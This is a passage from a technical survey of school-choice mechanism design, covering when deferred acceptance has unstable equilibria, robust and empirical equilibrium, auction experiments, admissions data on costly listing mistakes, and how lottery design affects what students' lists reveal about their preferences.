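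The bad equilibrium ends if type b-c-a submits its true list with even a small probability. Let π be the probability of this type and δ the probability that it is truthful. If γ lists c-a-b instead of her true preferences, she loses πδ times the difference in value to her between a and c. She therefore has to put a first whenever πδ is positive.

β cannot protect her from this loss. When α submits b-c-a, α never gets as far down as a, because c would always accept α. γ outranks β at a, so by putting a first she is certain to get it, whatever β submits.

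Once γ puts school a first, lying also hurts α. If α's true preferences are b-c-a and α submits b-a-c, the chain now leaves α at a, its last choice, whereas telling the truth would have led to c. So type b-c-a stops lying, and the assignment is stable at every profile in the set. This happens for any positive δ, but not for δ = 0.

The other students' lists must therefore vary, not only their types. A simpler example shows that making every type possible is not enough. In the two-person case of the top trading cycles rule, each person owns a house, and they swap if and only if each points to the other's house. Pointing to the house you prefer is a dominant strategy. Yet if both owners always point to their own house, whichever they prefer, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium under every prior. For the same reason, Artemov and colleagues assume in their analysis of large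 markets both that every type is possible and that each type is truthful with at least some small probability.

### Rules with no bad equilibria at all

A more demanding approach is to look for rules that have no bad equilibria under any beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, worked out when such rules exist. In a direct mechanism, each person reports only her own type. For each type, they start with every possible report and delete those that are not a best response to any belief about the others' types and reports. They then repeat the process with the reports that remain. The rule succeeds if the surviving reports always lead to the desired outcome. This is equivalent to requiring the desired outcome from every equilibrium on every type space.

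In their setting, each person's type is a number, and a single index summarizes how everyone's types affect her preferences. Two conditions determine whether the rule succeeds. The first, strict ex post incentive compatibility, requires that telling the truth be strictly better than every lie at every type profile when the others are truthful. The second, the contraction property, limits how much one person's preferences can depend on another's information.

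Their main example is a public good, such as a park, for I people. Person i has a type θ_i between 0 and 1 and values each unit of the good at

θ_i + w × (the sum of the others' types),

where w measures how much the others' information matters to her. With the right payments, truth is the unique best response to truth for every w. If the others misreport, however, her best response is to offset their errors:

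report_i = θ_i + w × Σ_{j≠i} (θ_j − report_j).

With three people and w = 1/4, for example, if two of them each understate their types by 0.2, the third should overstate hers by 0.1. Since types lie between 0 and 1, no report can be off by more than 1. After k rounds of deletion, no surviving report is off by more than (w(I − 1))^k. In the three-person example, this limit is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. It keeps shrinking toward zero, so only truthful reports survive every round.

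In general, the errors shrink to zero if w is less than 1/(I − 1). At or above that value, a person's beliefs about the others can completely cancel the effect of her own type on her preferences. With three people and w = 1/2, suppose a person of type θ is certain that both others have type 1 − θ. She then values each unit at θ + (1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is. All her possible types have the same preferences over outcomes, so no mechanism is guaranteed to separate them.

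The contraction property generalizes this bound. For any pattern of misreports, there must be at least one person, with some type and some misreport, whose index is higher at the true profile than at the reported one if she understates her type, and lower if she overstates it. This must hold whatever the others' types are and however they misreport within the pattern, so the effect of her own misreport must outweigh the effect of theirs. Bergemann and Morris proved that the two conditions are sufficient. They are also necessary if every change in a person's report affects the outcome for some reports of the others, and using a more elaborate mechanism does not remove the need for them.

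With private values, w is zero, so the contraction property always holds and only strictness is left. DA is far from strict; if it were strict, it would have no bad equilibria, and uncertainty would be unnecessary. A student who gets her first choice would also have got it with the rest of her list in any other order, and γ's true list did no better than listing c alone. Such ties make fragile best responses possible. A district using DA therefore cannot rule out bad equilibria under all beliefs, since students might know each other's types exactly. It has to rely on students being uncertain, on bad equilibria being implausible, or on both.

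### Which bad equilibria are plausible?

The usual way to rule out γ's list is to assume that people never play weakly dominated strategies, as most refinements of Nash equilibrium have done since the 1970s. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, object that subjects in experiments keep playing such strategies, even in games where telling the truth is a dominant strategy. They start instead from a behavioural regularity called weak payoff monotonicity, which means that a player chooses one action more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff, given what the other players do. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that behaviour with this property can approach arbitrarily closely.

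Payoff monotonicity guarantees the truthful reporting that the α, β, γ example needed. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy, so no lie has a higher expected payoff, and no type submits any lie more often than the true list. If students must rank all three schools, there are six possible lists, so every type of α submits the true one with probability at least 1/6. Putting c first then lowers γ's expected payoff if she thinks α might have type b-c-a.

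If γ is certain that α has type b-a-c, the unstable outcome remains plausible. When α and β are truthful, all six complete lists get γ into c, so payoff monotonicity allows her to submit each of them equally often. Two of the six put c first, so the assignment would then be unstable a third of the time.

In Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical strategy-proofness*, this contrast becomes a general result for private values. It relies on two definitions.

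- A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change the outcome by lying without also changing her own payoff. DA is bossy, because γ's lie changes the schools that α and β get but not her own.
- Information is interior if every combination of types has positive probability. Complete information, where everyone knows everyone's type, is the opposite extreme.

Velez and Brown show that bad equilibria of a strategy-proof rule are plausible only if the rule is bossy and information is not interior. Top trading cycles is non-bossy when preferences are strict, so every empirical equilibrium gives the truthful outcome under every common prior. In the house example, each owner who wants to swap points to the other's house at least half the time. An owner who points to their own house therefore gives up a chance of the swap, which rules out the equilibrium in which nobody moves.

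For bossy rules, interior information gives the same guarantee if the rule satisfies a weaker condition. If a lie changes the outcome without affecting the liar's payoff at one profile, the same lie must hurt her at some other profile, which makes it a fragile best response. DA meets this condition, and so does the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. That auction is bossy because a losing bidder can often change the price without affecting her own payoff.

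The result needs less than interior information. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2026) calls a student's lie exposed if the truth would do strictly better against some combination of the others' true types that she considers possible. Since every type is truthful at least some of the time, she meets that combination with positive probability. By the expected-loss argument, she therefore never tells an exposed lie in a plausible equilibrium. For γ, one extra possible type of α is enough to expose both lists that put c first. But if even one student has an unexposed lie that changes the outcome when the others are truthful, some plausible equilibrium under DA gives the wrong outcome.

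Checking students one at a time may not be enough, because lies that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value the object at 10, 5 and 5. If one of the low bidders bids 4 instead of 5, the price is still 5. If both bid 4, it falls to 4. When at most one person in a state could tell unexposed lies that change the outcome without lowering her own payoff, Velez and Brown can determine whether every plausible equilibrium works in that state. With two or more such people, the answer can depend on details of their payoffs.

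Velez and Brown's theorems also draw a sharp distinction where behaviour probably changes gradually. In the theorems, a type with probability one in a million rules out a lie just as well as one with probability one half. But when people are almost certain of each other's types, such a lie lowers the liar's expected payoff very little, and Velez and Brown note that their guarantee may then apply only to behaviour very close to equilibrium. How close it must be is an open question.

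### Evidence from experiments

The best test so far is Velez and Brown's reanalysis of an auction experiment that James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim published in 2007. Subjects bid in groups of four for thirty rounds, with new groups each round. In each round, a group took part in several second-price auctions. Bidders kept the same values throughout the round but had more information about each other's values in each successive auction. In the first auction, they knew only their own value and the distribution from which the others' values were drawn. In the last, they knew all four values. Velez and Brown compare these two conditions, with 300 auctions in each.

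| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Highest-value bidder wins at the second-highest value (last 25 rounds) | 74.4% | 38.4% |
| Highest-value bidder wins (last 25 rounds) | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| Average gap between price and second-highest value (last 25 rounds) | 1.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Average revenue, when the second-highest value averages 56.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 |

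In both conditions, nearly all subjects played best responses in the second half of the experiment, so poor play cannot explain the difference. The bidders who knew all the values had settled near an equilibrium with the wrong price. A losing bidder could see how high she could bid without winning, so she could safely bid above her own value. When she did not know the others' values, the same bid might have won her the object at a loss.

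The comparison is fairly well controlled because the same people faced the same values, although always in the same order. It rests on only two sessions, too few for a session-level test to detect any difference. The differences are highly significant in subject-level tests.

Payoff monotonicity does not fully describe what the losing bidders did. They often bid just below the highest value, which pushed the price up, and Andreoni, Che and Kim attribute this to spite. Velez and Brown reply that the spite disappeared when values were private, so it seems to matter only where lying does not lower the bidder's payoff. Their guarantee under interior information also requires only that people near equilibrium tell the truth some of the time, which is much weaker than payoff monotonicity. The reply defends the guarantee persuasively, but it does not explain the size and direction of the errors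 under complete information.

Two other experiments found bad equilibria under narrow uncertainty, but neither included a comparable treatment with wide uncertainty. In 2006 Timothy Cason and colleagues had pairs of subjects play a mechanism for choosing a public project for eight to ten rounds. Many did not play their dominant strategies, yet by the end virtually all were playing best responses to the other subjects. In the same year Paul J. Healy reported on groups of five who chose the level of a public good over fifty rounds, using a mechanism with dominant strategies. He observed play close to equilibria in weakly dominated strategies but not close to the dominant-strategy equilibrium. Subjects in both experiments were not told the others' payoffs, but those payoffs never changed, so subjects could learn what to expect and disregard other possibilities.

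Experiments give good support to the assumption that people sometimes tell the truth. Velez and Brown's 2019 survey covers ten experimental studies of dominant-strategy mechanisms, and in every one subjects played dominant strategies more often than they would have by choosing at random. Four of the studies had enough data to compare the payoffs of the actions subjects chose with the payoffs of those they didn't. The chosen actions had higher average payoffs in all 30 sessions, and in 28 of the 30 when Velez and Brown excluded dominant choices.

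People sometimes violate the stricter requirements of payoff monotonicity. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, one group of players had two dominant strategies and chose them 51.1% and 19.4% of the time, although the two always gave equal payoffs. Bidders in several auctions also favoured multiples of five. Velez and Brown show that their 2019 results still hold under a weaker assumption, that the probability of choosing an action is at least some fixed fraction of the probability of choosing any alternative that is no better.

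In auctions where values are whole numbers, every plausible equilibrium gives the truthful outcome if each bidder with value v thinks the highest rival value could be v − 1 and could be v + 1. This holds however certain bidders are about everything else. Velez and Brown list finding the corresponding condition for students under DA as an open problem.

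## Large markets: many possible lists, one assignment

The expected-loss argument rules out a careless list even when the student would lose almost nothing by submitting it. Real applicants do not seem that careful. Admissions records show many mistakes under DA, most of them harmless to the applicant.

### Frequent mistakes, few losses

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a list is truthful, because they do not know the applicant's preferences. But some universities offer the same course both with and without financial support, and applicants can list either version or both. Since nobody should want to pay more for the same course, an applicant who ranks the version without support higher, or lists only that one, has made an identifiable mistake. Artemov and colleagues compare three studies that count such mistakes.

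| | Applicants who could make the mistake | Made it | Lost by it, lower bound | Lost by it, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions, Hungary | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 (4%) | 1,479 (9%) |
| College admissions, Australia | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 (1%) | 201 (20%) |
| Graduate admissions, Israel | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 (2%) | 10 (8%) |

The last two columns give percentages of the applicants who made the mistake. The mistake hurt an applicant if correcting her list, while all other lists stayed the same, would have changed her assignment. The studies give bounds because nobody knows where she would have ranked the cheaper course. For Australia, the lower bound is calculated by placing it below all the other subsidised courses on her list, and the upper bound by placing it first.

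The Australian data come from the state of Victoria in 2007, where full fees were about A$17,000 a year and the median subsidised fee was about A$7,000. The 35% applies only to an unusual group, applicants who had listed at least one full-fee course that also had a subsidised version. *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) also reports figures for a wider sample of 27,922 applicants, of whom 3.6% made the mistake and between 0.05% and 0.72% were worse off because of it.

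The same study gives good evidence on why applicants leave out the cheaper course, which usually has the higher cutoff. Among the 2,915, applicants whose admission score was ten percentile points lower were 5.5 percentage points more likely to make the mistake, holding constant their results in a general aptitude test that plays no part in admission. Applicants with weaker aptitude results also made more mistakes, so misunderstanding the rule probably matters too. But mistakes that left applicants worse off became more common as admission scores rose, since a higher score puts more courses within reach. Victorian applicants could revise their lists after learning their scores. From the first lists to the final ones, the number of applicants who left out a subsidised course rose while the number who lost by it fell, so most of them seem to have been dropping courses they could not get.

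Better instructions may not change this. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer note that the Israeli applicants for graduate places in psychology had been told in many ways that honesty was safe. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), parents and students also often misreported under DA, with little effect on where they were placed.

The newest Hungarian figures are less reassuring, with 11% of college applicants passing up a free chance of a tuition waiver (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*). Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these mistakes were consequential, and those cost applicants $6,600 on average. The average across all the mistakes, including the harmless ones, was roughly $800 to $1,200. However, applicants made more of these mistakes when the expected cost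 was lower. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* adds that they made more when admission with a waiver became more selective.

### Robust equilibrium

Artemov, Che and He designed robust equilibrium to allow for mistakes like these. They write about applicants and colleges, but the model applies equally to students and schools.

A market of size k has k students and C schools. The number of schools stays fixed as k grows, and school c has about kS_c seats, where S_c is between 0 and 1. Each student's type θ = (u, s) consists of her utility u from each school and her score s at each school, with scores between 0 and 1. Types are independent draws from a distribution η. A student knows η and her own type, but not other students' types. Full support means that η has positive density at every combination of utilities and scores.

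A strategy can randomize between lists, and students can have different strategies. The strategies are regular if there is some number τ > 0, possibly tiny, such that every student, whatever her type, submits her true list with probability at least τ.

Let U_i^k(R, θ_i) be the expected payoff that student i, of type θ_i, gets from list R in a market of size k when the others follow their strategies σ. The strategies form a robust equilibrium if, for every ε > 0, there is a size K such that in all markets with k > K students

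U_i^k(σ_i(θ_i), θ_i) ≥ max_R U_i^k(R, θ_i) − ε

for every student i in the market and every type θ_i. The true list is a dominant strategy, so the maximum on the right is simply what she would get by being truthful. The condition therefore limits how much each student loses by being untruthful, and it makes no assumption about why she is. Setting ε to zero would give Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The allowance of ε makes a big difference. Fack, Grenet and He (2018) show in *Beyond Truth-Telling* that without it, full support forces everyone to be truthful if students lose nothing by submitting long lists. Whatever a student's scores, there is some chance that everyone else scores lower at every school. She would then get whichever school she listed first, so she has to put her favourite there. Since everyone else does the same, there is also some chance that students with higher scores fill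 her favourite school and that all the others score below her. She would then get the school she listed second, so that has to be her true second choice. The same argument applies to each later place on the list, as long as there are enough students to fill the schools above. It relies on uncertainty about scores as well as preferences, whereas the α, β, γ example had fixed priorities.

In a city with 10,000 students, an average student has almost no chance of outscoring everyone else, and robust equilibrium does not require her to respond to that chance.

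### Why size alone is not enough

Suppose a single school has seats for half of the students, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone applies. The cutoff is then close to the median score. With 100 students, the cutoff varies across draws of students with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a student with a score of 0.45 gets in about 16% of the time. With 10,000 students, the standard deviation is about 0.005 and her chance is effectively zero. She would therefore give up a 16% chance of admission by leaving the school off her list in the small market, but effectively no chance in the large one. A student with a score of 0.499 still has a chance of about 42% in the large market and should list the school, but very few students are that close to the cutoff.

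This example assumes that students are price-takers, meaning that no single student's list changes the cutoffs much. Students are not price-takers in the enlarged version of Roth's example. When one γ student switches to her true list, the cutoffs at a and b jump, and the two schools that looked feasible to her no longer are.

The cutoff at a can jump because no applicant to a has a score there between 1/3 and 2/3. The only students with scores in that range are γ students, and they list only c. Raising the cutoff from 1/3 to 2/3 therefore turns nobody away.

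Full support and regularity close this gap. At every score level, some students like school c best, and at least a fraction τ of them say so. If the cutoff at c rises from p_c to p_c′ while the other cutoffs stay fixed, the share of students asking for c falls by at least

ξτ(p_c′ − p_c),

where ξ is a positive constant that depends on how thinly η spreads the students. One student changes the share asking for any school by at most 1/k. With the other cutoffs held fixed, the cutoff at c therefore has to move by no more than 1/(kξτ) to absorb her. With 10,000 students, ξ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, for example, this is 0.02. Rejection chains still occur, but a typical one soon reaches a student whose next choice has room for her.

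### Cutoffs that no single student can move

When a cutoff moves, though, the others move in response, so the bound for one school does not settle the matter. Artemov and colleagues deal with all the schools together in their Proposition 1. Let P^k_(0) be the cutoffs in a market of size k when everyone follows σ, and let P^k_(i) be the cutoffs when student i switches to her true list. For any regular strategies, there is a fixed list of cutoffs p and a sequence of ever larger markets along which, with probability one,

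sup_i ‖P^k_(i) − p‖ → 0.

The double bars denote the largest difference at any school, and the supremum covers every possible switcher and the case where nobody switches. The cutoffs thus become predictable no matter which student changes her list.

The proof has three steps.

1. Fix some cutoffs and count the students who ask for each school. Since each student contributes only 1/k to a school's share, the share rarely strays from its mean. The probability that it strays by more than a in a given direction is at most e^(−2ka²), which is about 0.0003 for k = 10,000 and a = 0.02.
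2. The mean shares change smoothly as the cutoffs change. A standard compactness theorem then gives a sequence of markets along which they settle on a limit. One student's switch moves them by at most 1/k, so the limit is the same whoever switches.
3. Run DA on the limiting shares and on the actual ones, with every cutoff starting at zero and rising as schools fill up. At each step, the bound ξτ keeps a small error in the shares from becoming a large error in the cutoffs. Then do the same for the version of DA in which schools make the offers and cutoffs fall from one. Under full support, Azevedo and Leshno's theorem says that the limiting market has only one stable assignment, so the rising and falling cutoffs meet at p. The actual cutoffs are squeezed between them.

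If all students use the same strategy, the result holds for the whole sequence of markets. Otherwise the cutoffs may not converge. Artemov and colleagues construct an example with two schools in which students join the market in blocks, each far larger than all earlier blocks combined. The blocks alternate between students who are truthful and students who mostly submit empty lists, so the cutoffs keep oscillating between zero and about one half or more. These strategies are regular, but they are not a robust equilibrium.

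### Why the lists stay free

A student who knows the cutoffs only has to rank her favourite feasible school above every other feasible school. Artemov and colleagues call a list that does this a stable response to the cutoffs. Suppose a student's preferences over four schools are 1-2-3-4 and only school 1 is out of her reach. She could submit 65 lists, counting incomplete lists and the empty one, and 21 of them are stable responses. One of these is 2-4-3-1, which puts her favourite school last and reverses her order of 3 and 4.

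Theorem 1 constructs a robust equilibrium from such lists. Let p be the cutoffs the limiting market would have if everyone were truthful, and let δ and τ be small positive numbers. Any student whose score is within δ of the cutoff at some school submits her true list. Every other student does so with probability τ, and otherwise submits an untruthful stable response to p.

At the cutoffs p, each student's list gets her the same school as her true list would, so p still clears the market and the actual cutoffs converge to it. Once they are within δ of p, a student with no score near a cutoff can get into exactly the schools she expected, and her list is a best response. If the cutoffs are further than δ from p with probability 0.001 and the best school is worth 10, she loses at most 0.01 on average. Students with a score near a cutoff lose nothing because they list truthfully. Since δ and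 τ can be arbitrarily small, almost all students may submit untruthful lists.

Many empirical studies assume only weak truth-telling, under which a student lists her favourite schools in the right order but may stop before the end. The lists in Theorem 1 violate even this weaker assumption. Universal truth-telling is also a robust equilibrium, so equilibrium does not determine which lists students submit, and the theorem does not predict that they will misreport.

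### Why the assignment is fixed

By Theorem 2, any regular robust equilibrium is asymptotically stable, meaning that the share of students who get their favourite feasible school converges in probability to one. By a corollary, the share who get the same school as they would if everyone reported their preferences truthfully also converges to one.

The fact that no student loses much by her list does not by itself imply that few students miss out on a feasible school. In Roth's example, the γ students lose nothing by their lists, yet each of them misses two feasible schools that she prefers to her own.

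The proof is by contradiction. If the theorem is false, then in arbitrarily large markets there is a real chance that a sizeable share of students miss their favourite feasible school. By Proposition 1, we can choose a sequence of these markets in which the cutoffs converge to some p. We then set aside the students who have a score within δ of a cutoff, and those for whom two schools, or a school and no place at all, differ in value by less than δ. There are few such students if δ is small.

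Suppose one of the remaining students submits, 5% of the time, a list that is not a stable response to p. In nearly all of those cases, her true list would get her a school worth at least δ more, because her switch would hardly move the cutoffs. She would therefore gain about 0.05δ on average by being truthful, and this gain does not shrink as the market grows. A robust equilibrium rules out such a gain, so almost all of the remaining students must submit stable responses almost all the time. A student who does so gets her favourite feasible school.

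The wide range of student types makes demand respond smoothly to the cutoffs, which prevents the long rejection chains that support unstable equilibria. Separately, students' uncertainty about the cutoffs disappears as the market grows, because the random draws of individual students average out. A student then has no reason to rank an out-of-reach school carefully, but she still has good reason to rank her favourite feasible school above the other feasible ones.

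### Two related results

In 2004, Ehud Kalai showed that approximate equilibria of many large games are nearly ex post equilibria. His result, which he extended with Joyee Deb in 2015, requires that one player's effect on any other player's payoff shrink as the game grows. Artemov and colleagues point out that imposing this requirement in their setting would amount to assuming price-taking. DA can violate it at any market size, as the enlarged version of Roth's example shows. Most of the technical work in their paper derives price-taking from assumptions about types and strategies.

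Fack and colleagues reached a similar conclusion earlier in a different way. Their students are fully rational but face a cost when they list more schools, such as a fee, a limit on the length of the list, or the effort involved. A student leaves out a school when her chance of getting in is too small to justify the cost, so any cost above zero makes some types untruthful.

They show that equilibrium assignments are still asymptotically stable under two further assumptions. The first is that the share of types whose strategy still changes vanishes as the market grows, and the second is that every equilibrium of the limiting market leads to that market's unique stable assignment. The second assumption holds if listing a second school has any cost. In Roth's example, a cost helps because, if each student lists only one school, γ can take β's seat at a and keep it, since β has no second choice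 from which to displace α. When listing a second school is free, the assumption holds only if the priorities rule out cycles like the one in that example, as a common exam does.

Fack and colleagues' result is narrower than Theorem 2. Artemov and colleagues describe it as showing that one asymptotically stable sequence of equilibria exists, whereas Theorem 2 covers every regular robust equilibrium and allows for mistakes that leave students worse off. However, the cost model has the advantage of explaining why students misreport.

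Fack and colleagues also tested their approach on 1,590 students applying to 11 high schools in the south of Paris. Statistical tests rejected truth-telling in favour of stability, but did not reject stability against the weaker assumption that students avoid dominated lists. The tests depend on the assumed form of the students' preferences, so the researchers do not treat the results as definitive proof against truth-telling. The results are still encouraging for the theory, because a market with fewer than 150 students per school is not very large.

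### Forecasting a reform

A district that wants to forecast the effects of a reform first has to estimate what students want. In an example from Che and colleagues, four schools a, b, c and d have cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a student with a score of 0.7 at every school ends up at b. If the assignment is stable, she prefers b to a and c, the other two schools she could have attended. Her assignment is not evidence of how she feels about d, because she could not have got in. But if she left d off her list, a researcher who assumes weak truth-telling will conclude that she likes it less than every school she listed.

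Artemov and colleagues measured how much this matters in simulated markets with 1,800 students, 12 schools and 1,500 seats. All schools ranked students by the same score. The simulations compared three kinds of behaviour.

| | Everyone truthful | Some omit schools they would never attend | Some also omit schools where they have a small chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of list | 12 | 7.34 | 6.58 |
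| Students whose lists satisfy weak truth-telling | 100% | 50% | 44% |
| Students at their favourite feasible school | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Estimated effect of school quality, assuming weak truth-telling (true value 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Estimated effect of school quality, assuming stability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

"A small chance" here means that the student would end up at the school less than 30% of the time. The stability-based estimates vary more from sample to sample because they ignore most of what students wrote on their lists. Using that information helps when students are truthful, but it almost halves the estimated effect of quality when they omit schools.

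The simulated reform gave disadvantaged students priority over all others. A forecaster who assumed that students would submit the same lists as before could mispredict the assignments of 40% of the disadvantaged students. Estimating preferences under weak truth-telling reduced this error to 25%. Estimating them under stability, and then assuming truthful lists after the reform, reduced it to 4.5%. The 4.5% error is no lower when everyone is truthful, so it seems to reflect ordinary estimation error. It rises to 7.7% when some students omit schools where they have a small chance of admission.

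Using the old lists predictably understates how many disadvantaged students benefit from the reform. Many of these students had left out the popular schools because they could not get in, and the reform made those schools feasible. The reform actually made 91% of disadvantaged students better off. The estimate from the unchanged lists was 78% when students omitted only schools they would never attend, and 72% when they also omitted schools where they had a small chance of admission.

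These simulations favour the stability-based method because the forecaster knows the correct form of the preferences and the simulated students make only the kinds of mistakes that the theory allows. The results show how badly the other methods can do when students skip schools, but not how often real students do this.

Corollary 2 justifies assuming that students will submit truthful lists after the reform, even if none of them will. The estimation step needs the more cautious assumption because it uses data from students who may not have been truthful.

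### How far the assumptions hold

Students must know their own scores to leave a popular school off their lists safely. If a lottery held after the deadline decides who gets in, a student's chance at that school does not shrink to zero as the market grows.

They must also know η, the distribution of types. Individual draws average out, but a shock that affects everyone does not. If a new school might turn out popular or unpopular, its cutoff is uncertain however many students apply. A student whose score lies between the two possible cutoffs then has a reason to rank the school carefully. Past cutoffs help students guess η, but they help less when a district opens schools or changes its priorities.

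Full support can be relaxed. The theorems still hold when all schools rank students by the same score, which makes most combinations of scores impossible. But there must be some students at every score level. This condition fails when priorities consist of a few broad classes, such as "has a sibling at the school".

The assumption about truthful play is already weak, and Artemov and colleagues say it can be weakened further, to require only that some positive fraction of students report truthfully with some probability. In the three field studies, between 65% and 83% of the relevant applicants made no identifiable mistake. This makes the assumption easy to accept, although it does not prove that those applicants were truthful.

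The assumption of a fixed number of schools is harder to defend. Che and colleagues mention 450 programmes in New York City's middle school admissions and 1,400 in Chile's college admissions. Victoria had 1,899 in 2007, or about one for every 15 applicants in the wider sample. A programme that admits only a few students can have an unpredictable cutoff even in a very large system.

The theorems do not specify how large a market has to be, and the bounds in the proof are not a practical guide. An error in the shares can grow by a factor of λ at each step of DA, where λ is at least L/(ξτ) and L is an upper bound on how fast demand responds to the cutoffs. With L = 2, ξ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, λ is 40, and ten steps could multiply the error by about 10^16. The simulations and the Paris study suggest that markets far smaller than these bounds would require are large enough, at least with about a dozen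 schools.

Finally, students must lose very little by their mistakes. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, suggest they might lose more, because a student who hates disappointment may give up a small but real chance at a school she wants. They note that harmful misreports are most common among students with low or middling priority who want competitive programmes. If students know the cutoffs, loss aversion should matter only for the few whose scores are close to a cutoff, but it could affect many more if students misjudge them.

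Hungary's market is large, but the average loss of roughly $800 to $1,200 per mistake is hard to call negligible. According to Shorrer and Sóvágó's percentages, however, only about 1.4% to 2.1% of all applicants made a mistake that mattered, so the Hungarian assignment could be close to stable even though some students lose more than a robust equilibrium would allow. These percentages count only mistakes about tuition waivers, and nobody knows how many applicants left out a course they wanted and could have had.

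## Lotteries and unknown scores: which preferences students must reveal

Many students have to apply without knowing the lottery numbers or exam scores they would need to work out which schools they can safely leave off their lists. Boston, Chicago, Washington and New York use lotteries to break ties between students with equal priority, and families usually learn their numbers only after applying, though New York has begun to disclose them earlier on request. Applicants to New York's Specialized High Schools submit their lists before they get their test results, and students in Ghana submit theirs before they sit the national exam.

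In a large market, a student can predict the cutoffs but still can't predict her own lottery number or exam result. Che, Hahm and He (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences*, work out which parts of her list must match her true preferences, and how a researcher can use those parts to infer her preferences.

### One lottery number for every school

Suppose a district uses DA and fills three schools, a, b and c, purely by lottery. Under single tie-breaking, each student gets one number that counts at every school. In Che, Hahm and He's example, school a always has the highest cutoff and school c the lowest. For illustration, let the numbers run from 0 to 1 and the cutoffs be 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. There are then four cases for a student who prefers b to a and a to c.

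| Her lottery number | Probability | Feasible schools | Her favourite among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 0.3 | a, b, c | b |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | b, c | b |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | c | c |
| Below 0.1 | 0.1 | none | none |

Any number high enough for school a is also high enough for b, which she likes better, so she can put a anywhere below b or leave it off. The lists b-a-c, b-c-a and b-c all get her the same school at every draw.

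She has to be more careful with b and c. Suppose she values b at 10, a at 8, c at 4 and having no school at 0. Submitting a-b-c would lower her expected value by 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6, and c-b-a would lower it by 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6. Both lists are fragile best responses. For example, putting c first does no harm if her number is 0.2, but she loses a place at b if it is 0.5. Leaving out a is not fragile, since it never hurts her.

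If she had known in advance that her number was 0.2, any list that included c would have been optimal, so her list would have revealed nothing about how she ranks the three schools. Of the 16 possible lists, counting incomplete ones and the empty one, 11 include c. Because she does not know her number, only three lists are optimal, and all of them start with b.

A researcher still cannot assume that her list reflects her true preferences. Under weak truth-telling, the absence of a from the list b-c would mean that she prefers c to a, but she actually prefers a to c.

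### A separate lottery at each school

Under multiple tie-breaking, each student gets an independent number at every school. Suppose for comparison that the cutoffs stay the same. The student can now miss the cutoff at b and still meet those at a and c, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108. Submitting b-c-a therefore lowers her expected utility by 0.108 × (8 − 4), or about 0.43. Leaving a off lowers it by about 0.53, because there is also a 1.2% chance that a is the only school whose cutoff she meets. Her true list is now the only one that maximizes her expected utility.

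Che, Grenet and He attribute the difference to what a student can infer from a rejection. With a single lottery, a student whom b rejects knows that her number is below 0.4, so a would reject her too. With separate lotteries, she learns nothing from b's rejection about her chances at a, so a is a useful second choice.

More generally, a student must reveal that she prefers school x to school y if, at some draw, both are feasible and x is her favourite feasible school. Other comparisons may follow from these by transitivity. The table applies this rule to all six possible rankings under a single lottery, still with cutoffs of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

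| True preferences | Comparisons she must reveal | Lists that cost her nothing |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | All three | a-b-c |
| a-c-b | All three | a-c-b, a-c |
| b-a-c or b-c-a | b over a, b over c | b-a-c, b-c-a, b-c |
| c-a-b or c-b-a | c over a, c over b | Any of the five lists that start with c |

Under a single lottery, a school matters to a student only if she prefers it to every less selective school. Students whose favourite is the most selective school therefore reveal their whole ranking, while those whose favourite is the least selective reveal nothing about how they compare the other two. With separate lotteries, all six types of student must reveal all three comparisons, and each has only one optimal list. The choice of lottery therefore affects how much a district can learn from students' lists.

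Che, Hahm and He prove a general version of the result for separate lotteries. If a student's scores could take any combination of values between 0 and 1, and every cutoff lies strictly between those limits, then only her true list gets her the best feasible school at every draw. The condition on cutoffs matters because if c had spare seats, a student who liked c best would be certain of a place there and could list a and b in any order below it.

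Real districts rarely create this much uncertainty, even with separate lotteries, because most also have priority classes. Suppose school a has two classes. A student in its walk zone scores 0.5 plus half her lottery number, and any other student scores half her lottery number. If the cutoff is 0.7, a student in the zone needs a lottery number of at least 0.4, and a student outside it cannot get in whatever her number is. The student outside the zone can therefore list a wherever she likes or leave it out, just like a student who knows that her exam score is too low.

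An exam that students sit after submitting their lists works like a single lottery if every school uses the same result. A strong student may expect a high score, but schools still become available to her in a fixed order as her score rises. If she prefers one school to a more selective one, she can safely misplace the more selective school on her list.

### Stability at every draw

To extend the example to a whole market, Che, Hahm and He separate what a student knows when she applies from what she learns later. Her type consists of the value u that she places on each school and her known priority t. After she submits her list, a lottery or exam draws her scores from a distribution Φ_t that can depend on t. Schools can use any of three kinds of priority, and one city can contain all three:

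- Scores that students know when they apply.
- A finite number of priority classes, with ties broken by lottery. If a school has n classes, a student's score is t + λ/n, where t is 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n, and λ is her lottery number. The lottery can be single or multiple.
- A single exam with an unknown result, as long as the student could get any score.

As in the case of known scores, students play a robust equilibrium and are truthful with at least some small probability.

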